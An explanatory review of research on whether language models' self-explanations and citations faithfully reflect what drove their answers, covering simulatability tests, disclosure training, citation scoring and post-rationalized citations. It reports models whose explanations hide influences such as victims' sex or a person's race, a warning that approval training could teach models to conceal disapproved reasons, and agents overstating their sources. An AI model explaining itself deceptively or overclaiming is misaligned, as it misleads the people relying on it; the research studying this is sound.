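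One study of 75 models found that larger models in each family gave more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend with a different kind of explanation, in which the model rewrites the input so that its answer should change. Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation by running the model on the rewritten text. The answer changed about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size.

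These trends may be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Many common-sense questions have one natural route to the answer. As Siegel and colleagues point out, a competent model probably takes that route, and a model trained to sound plausible will describe it, so the explanation can match the reasoning even if the model has no insight into its own workings.

The test also misses some influences. It overlooks a sign of disease if the record already contains another sign that is enough to produce the answer, as does deleting features one at a time. The researchers look only for the inserted word itself in the explanation, so they count a synonym as an omission and "the word 'greyish' is irrelevant here" as a mention.

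### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, a doctor who knows what the model's diagnosis depended on should be better at predicting its diagnosis of a similar patient. They also changed the test for a practical reason. Earlier tests checked whether a model admits to following a planted hint, but newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to check.

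Their experiment has four steps. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. The researchers pick a second case that differs slightly from it. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first model's answer, and guesses what the first model will say about the second case. It makes one guess without the explanation and one with it. Finally, the first model answers the second case, which shows whether the guesses were right. If $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

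$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is $0.09/0.30=0.30$. The predictor now gets 21 of every 100 guesses wrong instead of 30, so the explanations have removed 30% of its errors. A negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse.

Mayne and colleagues took their cases from seven well-known datasets. Six contain records of real or simulated people, and the questions are whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer came back, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns over $50,000 and whether a bank customer will open a deposit. The seventh contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the records, each comparison case is another entry in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This avoids patients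 who couldn't exist and the odd sentences that random insertion produces.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
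| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, so the steady improvement with size in the word-insertion tests doesn't continue here. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. More reasoning before the answer also made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for a user helped the predictor more than the full reasoning traces, although the traces were over five times as long. The predictor may have had trouble picking out the important factors from 700 words of reasoning.

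Explanations improve accuracy partly by correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting a different answer. When the first model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Stronger predictors made fewer such mistakes even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones. A capable reader might therefore benefit less from an explanation than the average predictor did.

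Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found that self-explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident in predicting a model's answers. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had constructed the comparison questions. Their evaluators tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, which is the opposite of the bias Mayne's predictors had. Explanations reduced the evaluators' bias, most of all when the original answer was wrong.

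### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor as much as the model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was larger with self-explanations for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

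In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave her company soon. She was in her thirties and had a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job, low pay and less than two years at the company. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. For a comparison case with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the comparison case when they used that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they used the other model's.

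Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage of self-explanations might come from the reasoning trace, which the model can consult when it writes its explanation and an outsider can't. But the Gemma models, which write no such trace, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. The effect looks real, but it is small. In every family, explanations from other models, which knew only the case and the answer, achieved at least 88% of the gain from self-explanations.

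### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, though some of the guesses would probably have been wrong without the explanation too. The smallest models had the highest rates, and leading models of January 2026 ranged from about 6% to 8%.

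GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations in a driving dilemma. A car with failed brakes can continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also explained its first choice by a principle against active harm, then swerved after the swap. The men died in all four answers, but neither explanation gave the victims' sex as a reason. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but two identical reversals are less likely to be.

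In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned over $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. Yet the model gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. Across all the income questions, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task, and are not systematically hiding social bias.

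The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas. Reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictors worse, with a gain of −30%. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, the method produced a gain of 9% for one model and 3% for another.

The main results all concern questions with two possible answers, about cases described in a few short phrases. The heart disease records have 13 features, most of them grouped into broad categories such as "normal cholesterol". A real medical record may contain years of notes, and the doctor may want a treatment plan instead of a yes or no. Nobody yet knows whether self-explanations would help her predict how such a plan would change. The models also had no obvious incentive to conceal their reasons.

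Even a very high gain would not give the doctor a reason to believe the diagnosis. On the heart disease questions, the models were right only about 48% to 61% of the time, so good explanations could help people predict answers that were little better than guesses. The models' stated confidence indicated how well an explanation would help predict the model's answers, but it was a poor guide to whether the model was right. Explanations given with high confidence raised predictors' accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for those given with low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were correct 57% of the time and the low-confidence ones 68%, though the 68% figure rests on fewer cases because the models seldom expressed low confidence.

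### Training models to disclose influences

If researchers can measure how faithfully a model explains its answers, they can also try to train for faithfulness, much as developers can train a model to cite the supplied document it relied on. Correct examples are hard to find, because a person can write down the right diagnosis in advance but not the factors that will influence a particular model. Those factors differ between models and can shift during training.

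Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by using the model's own behaviour. They ran the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on questions with and without an insertion, and recorded whether the answer changed. Some insertions were a random word. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". Others were someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

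Researchers first used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these reports and the insertions' actual effects rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when researchers asked the same models to explain an answer, the explanations often omitted the influential insertion or stated that it had made no difference.

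Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the explanations directly. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and otherwise earned 0. Training raised the probability of explanations that scored above the average of the 16. Half of the examples contained an influential insertion, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

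The table gives Phi-CCT scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion. The new datasets contain types of question that were not in the models' training data.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
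| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Disclosure of inserted opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, but disclosure of inserted random words hardly did. Opinions take a few standard forms that a model can learn to recognise anywhere, while random words follow no such pattern. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak, most clearly for Llama, which scored 0.178, though the paper's text and results table disagree about which kind it had trained on. A model that has learned to admit following a teacher's opinion may therefore still not disclose the influence of a recording machine's brand.

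The gains may also be smaller than they look. Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions as influential or not before training began and kept those labels throughout. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have shifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without any improvement in disclosure.

The reward can also count an explanation as a success when it discloses very little. In one question, the model had to say what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Adding the word "tutorially" to one option, so that it read "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", made the model switch from that option to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, a model explained that Remy would want to be concise, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned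 the full reward because it contained the inserted word, even though the model did not say that the word had changed its answer and argued against the answer it had just given.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution to make training examples. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" might reduce the probability of "negative" the most, so "hate" becomes the target explanation. They trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples. Some versions learned to name the word, others to redact it, and others to replace it with a word that should reverse the answer.

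Researchers scored each explanation by editing the text as the explanation indicated and checking whether the model's answer changed. On short messages labelled by sentiment, the words the smaller model named passed this test 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. The replacements the larger model suggested went from 30% to 60%. Training only on the correct sentiment labels did not produce similar gains. A few scores on other tasks fell. Models trained to explain in one style generally got better at the others too, which suggests that they learned more than a format.

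The smaller model's explanations passed the test 30% of the time, close to the 34% for the target explanations it was trained on. The targets' rate was low because hiding a single word often isn't enough to change an answer. Both the targets and the test depend on hiding words, so the scores show that a model can learn to report the result of that procedure. This would still save computation, because the attribution method needs a separate run for every word, while the trained model just states a word.

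### Whether such tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), object that tests of this kind compare a model's outputs only with its other outputs. A model is self-consistent if its answers and explanations fit together, but the computation behind the explanation may still have little to do with the computation behind the answer. Similarly, a press officer who has learned to predict a minister's decisions could give reasons that fit every one of them without learning how the minister decides.

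The CC-SHAP measure uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to a model's answer and how much it contributed to the model's explanation. It then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. Some models whose outputs looked consistent used the input very differently when answering and when explaining. On one set of 100 questions, average scores for explanations written before the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18.

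CC-SHAP examines more than the model's outputs, but it assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the same input words as the answer, which isn't always true. A model that ignored a patient's age in its diagnosis, for example, has to use her age in the explanation to write "I did not take her age into account". Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, not as proof of faithfulness.

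There is no agreed standard for testing faithfulness, so the choice of test affects which explanations count as faithful. Dhaini and colleagues ranked models' explanations using two published measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests rely on assumptions that don't hold for self-explanations.

Mayne and colleagues answer the objection by judging an explanation on whether it helps people predict how a model will behave on similar cases. People mostly want explanations for this purpose, so one that improves their predictions is successful, whatever happened inside the network. LIME is useful in the same way, since it matches a network's outputs and not its workings. On this view, the doctor doesn't need to know how the model works internally, provided that the predictions are accurate.

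Evidence that an explanation predicts a model's answers applies only to the kinds of case tested. Suppose the heart model relies on the brand of the recording machine but gives as its reason that the patient came from the cardiac ward. This explanation predicts the model's answers perfectly in the hospital that supplied the training data, where ward and brand always go together, but fails in the doctor's hospital, where they don't. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues do, makes this failure harder to detect, because no real pair of patients in the first hospital differs in only one of the two.

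Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained for both faithfulness and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons. If such cases were rare, its average score would hardly change.

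## Citing sources for an answer

A self-explanation describes the model, so the doctor can test it only by running the model again, but a citation gives her a source outside the model to check. If the model's answer is that endurance training can thicken the walls of a healthy heart, and it cites a cardiology guideline, she can open the guideline and look for the claim. Few other justifications from a language model are as easy to check, but checking helps only if the source contains the claim, which it often doesn't.

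### How a model comes to cite a source

Most systems that cite sources first search for passages that may help answer the question, then give them to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model adds citations as it writes, or a separate program adds them afterward. A person or another program can then check each claim against its source.

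*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of adding citations. In one, ChatGPT read five 100-word Wikipedia passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and a program then looked for the passage that best matched each sentence. The answers included similar shares of the expected facts, 40% with the first method and 38% with the second. But the cited passages fully supported 74% of the sentences with the first method and only 27% with the second.

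The search can also miss the right source. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed citations from scientific papers and had models search for the cited work. A small model, Qwen3-4B, found it 49% of the time, and 60% after training that rewarded correct matches. The best model tested, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72%. Some misses may be harmless, because another paper could support the sentence equally well. A match also doesn't show that the cited work supports the sentence, because human authors cite badly too.

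### Attribution, recall and precision

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple test of support. A statement $s$ is attributable to identified sources if the system supplies a source $P$ and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". The reader first fills in whatever the statement takes from its context. For example, "He was 25 years old" might mean that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 passes the test, even though the reader has to calculate his age.

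Gao and colleagues turned this idea into two scores. Let $C$ be the set of passages cited for a sentence $s$, and let $\phi(C,s)$ be 1 if those passages together fully support the sentence and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the average of $\phi(C,s)$ over all sentences, with 0 for any sentence that has no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

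$$\phi(\{c\},s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1,$$

which means that it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations manage without it. A citation counts towards precision if it isn't irrelevant and its sentence has full support.

Suppose the doctor asks whether training could explain her patient's electrocardiogram, and the search returns three (invented) passages. Passage A says that endurance training can thicken the heart's walls, B says that endurance athletes often have a slow pulse, and C is about athletes' diets. The model writes four sentences:

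| Sentence | Cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance training can thicken the heart's walls. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Endurance training can thicken the heart's walls, and athletes often have a slow pulse. | A, B, C | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 3 |
| A slow pulse in an athlete is always harmless. | B | No | 0 of 1 |
| This patient needs no further tests. | None | No | None |

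Recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Both scores weight all sentences equally, even though the two unsupported ones are the most likely to affect the patient's care. A system can also get nearly perfect scores by copying the top search result and citing it, whether or not it answers the question, so Gao and colleagues also score correctness and fluency.

### Quoting the source

When a citation points to a long document, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that gave a short quotation with each answer. When the model began a quotation, the program allowed it to produce only text that appeared word for word in the retrieved document, so the model could not invent quotes.

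To train GopherCite, the researchers had people compare pairs of answers and judge whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They fine-tuned the model on answers that passed both tests. They then trained a second model to predict the human ratings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

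GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, so the choice of quotation could not have influenced the answer, though the document could have. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reason for its answer.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on 130 research questions in 2026. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues describe how a program split each model's report into sentences, paired the sentences with their links and fetched the linked pages. It then checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

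| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed the fact check. A reader who clicks a link and checks only that the page is on topic would therefore miss most of the failures.

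Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (such as searches) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

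Some of the failures may come from the test itself. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain, so a failed claim may well be true. The judge also checks each link separately. In the example about the athlete, the second sentence would fail for each of its three links, although passages A and B together support it. Models that search more may combine more sources in one sentence, which could explain part of the decline with depth. A link at the end of a passage also counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if the model added it only for the last one. The judge of relevance received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down.

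According to the paper's main text, people reviewed 50 to 100 of the judgments, but the text doesn't include the rate of agreement or the name of the judge model. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same judge assessed them all. The fall from 79% to 17% is probably too large to be only an artefact, though it comes from a single model.

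### Claims stronger than their sources

Newer systems can also draw conclusions that go further than the documents they cite allow. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for this problem, which they call smoothing, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. One agent's report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than designs based on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. A paper it cited reported that its system beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed the system scoring lower on an automatic test.

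Checking a claim against a single passage can miss this, because the passage does support it. Singha Roy and colleagues had one program search all of a report's cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and another search them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then compared the conclusion with everything found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the share of such claims was:

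| System | Claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two best systems, so reading more pages can't account for most of the differences between systems. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within a single system the number of documents made almost no difference to smoothing. This is some evidence that more sources don't lead to worse claims, but it isn't a direct test because nobody set the number of documents in advance, as Onweller and colleagues did with tool calls.

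Models can sometimes catch these overstatements if someone asks them to check. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined AI systems' claims that an earlier paper closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims about papers the researchers supplied. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

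Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and a claim can lose its source as one agent passes notes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that wrote research notes made mistakes in 71% of them. But about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that assembled the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Citation recall rose by 5% after the researchers told this agent to avoid uncited notes and replaced the notes with extracts from the sources.

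### Medicine and law

Doctors have little time to read guidelines in full, so in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give them quotations sufficient to confirm each claim. They asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had the models attach an exact quotation to every claim. They used a program to check the wording and a judge model to assess whether each quotation fully supported its claim.

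| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For instance, it might recommend a drug without giving the dose stated in the claim, so the doctor would have to open the guideline or take the dose on trust. The last column shows the results after Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the models had read for better quotations. For about three-quarters of the Opus 5 claims that had lacked full support, the guidelines contained enough to support the claim, but the model had quoted too little.

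Models have also done poorly with medical sources on the open web. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The failure rate is higher for whole responses because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement responses would pass ($0.7^5$).

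In law, a checker may first have to find out whether the cited case exists. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation of GPT-4 and tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. It argues that such rates depend on how complete the reference database is. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that 2,854 of 27,949 citations extracted from legal briefs were missing from the database CourtListener. Most of those were citations to the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis, so a program that treated every missing entry as invented would wrongly accuse many lawyers. Even a real case may not support the argument it is cited for, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports that legal evaluations rarely check this for each claim.

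### Programs that judge support

Reading every cited page takes too long for large tests, so programs made most of the judgments behind these percentages. Gao and colleagues used an entailment model, which checks whether one text establishes another. Other researchers give written instructions to a general language model. *Dr.Credit* (2026) tells the model to split a claim into its factual parts and give 2 points if the sources directly support every part, 1 if they support only some and 0 if they support none. The model must use only the supplied text and ignore how authoritative the source is.

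A judge that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments on four datasets of cited answers. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
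| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck (built to check claims) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. Letting it read twice as much text didn't help. Long answers alone can't be the cause, because the model was again the best on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Good results on other datasets were also a poor guide to which scorer to use. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, its AUC averaged 0.17 below that of the best scorer for that dataset.

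Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, avoided such collapses, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. In a separate trial, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items. They agreed closely with each other (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with people (about 0.47), so using a second model to confirm a judge's verdicts is a weak check. Ding and colleagues advise testing any scorer against human labels from the dataset where it will be used.

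### A source that supports a claim without influencing it

A model may have learned from its training data that endurance training thickens the heart's walls. It can write this from memory and cite a passage in a medical guideline that agrees. A doctor can still use the citation to check the claim, but she can't infer that the model based its answer on the guideline. If next year's edition contradicts the claim, the model may go on giving the old answer.

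*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful and calls this post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

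When asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available. The model switched its citation to the altered text for 14%, 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

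In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% in a control run without the added words. The control was essential because the first result alone could be mistaken for strong evidence of post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their figures measure how often four copied words can redirect a citation. The original answer may still have come from the article about Ledger, though a citation that can be redirected so easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from. Three models trained with rewards for correct answers had rates about the same as, or slightly worse than, those of the model they started from. The experiment could have detected a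 change of about 7 percentage points.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. By swapping activations between the two runs, they found which parts of the network made it more likely to produce the opening bracket of a citation instead of a full stop.

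The early layers compare names. If "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question, the activation at the second "Uganda" reflects the match. The question has the same wording in both runs, yet swapping that one activation between them was enough to restore or break the citation. Many units in the middle layers add to the effect, and later layers raise the probability of the citation's bracket. A 20% amplification of the units that favoured citation restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening the units required for citation removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

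The network's representation of the answer was not among the main influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that the model can decide to cite in parallel with producing the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than the experiment shows. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time.

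### Training a model to say what it relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report which supplied information changed their answers. They gave a model a question with one extra piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, that pointed to a particular answer. The model had to end its reply with a line stating what it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one rerun. They counted it as not influential if the model hadn't originally given that answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three reruns. They left out the remaining cases, in which the model had originally given the suggested answer and gave it again in two reruns.

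The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often the model credits information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that didn't. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that changed its answers but also 65% of those that didn't, so its score was (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Eleven frontier models scored from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers.

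Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on their own replies, with only the last line rewritten to match the results of the reruns. They call the method CREDIT. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with users' suggestions:

| Version | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
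| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning trace | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The model trained to disclose influence in its reasoning trace did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers never included the disclosure.

A model could score well on this test by simply crediting the suggestion whenever its answer agrees with it, because models seldom reach the suggested wrong answer without help. But users would learn nothing from this rule that they can't already see. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored the answers that agreed with the suggestion separately. Training still raised balanced accuracy on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned more than the rule.

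The training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The ability carried over in part to other kinds of information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for hints in a question's metadata, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75. A model trained on users' suggestions alone got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs. The questions had short answers, and nobody has shown that the method works for a long report with dozens of sources. The reruns also can't detect a passage that made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

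### Faithful citations of false sources

A model can correctly name the source it used and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also used passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. If a trained model adopts such an answer and names the passage, the citation is faithful and the passage supports the answer, but the answer is false. Training Qwen3-8B to disclose its sources also did not make it harder to mislead. When users suggested a wrong answer, it answered 59% of questions correctly before training and 57% afterwards.

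The measures of support deliberately exclude the quality of the source. Rashkin and colleagues leave it to other tests, and the judge in *Dr.Credit* must disregard it. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative collections. If a model accurately cites a withdrawn guideline, the citation passes every test of recall, precision and influence. The doctor can catch the error only if she notices that the guideline is out of date.

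## Answers that come with a checkable certificate

A doctor who checks a claim against a guideline still has to trust the guideline. For some questions, a model can supply data that settle the matter without any trusted source. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 4 and adds two more numbers, 2 and −7. A short checking program confirms that 4 divides 212 and 60, and that

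$$2\times 212-7\times 60=424-420=4.$$

The divisions show that 4 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 60 also divides 2 × 212 − 7 × 60, which is 4.

If the model had answered 2, it would have passed the division test, since 2 divides both 212 and 60. But both numbers are multiples of 4, so adding and subtracting multiples of them can only give a multiple of 4, and no pair of coefficients can produce 2. If the model had answered 8, it could have supplied the coefficients 4 and −14, because 4 × 212 − 14 × 60 = 8, but it would have failed the division test, since 212 ÷ 8 is 26.5. Every wrong answer fails at least one of the two tests, whatever coefficients the model supplies.

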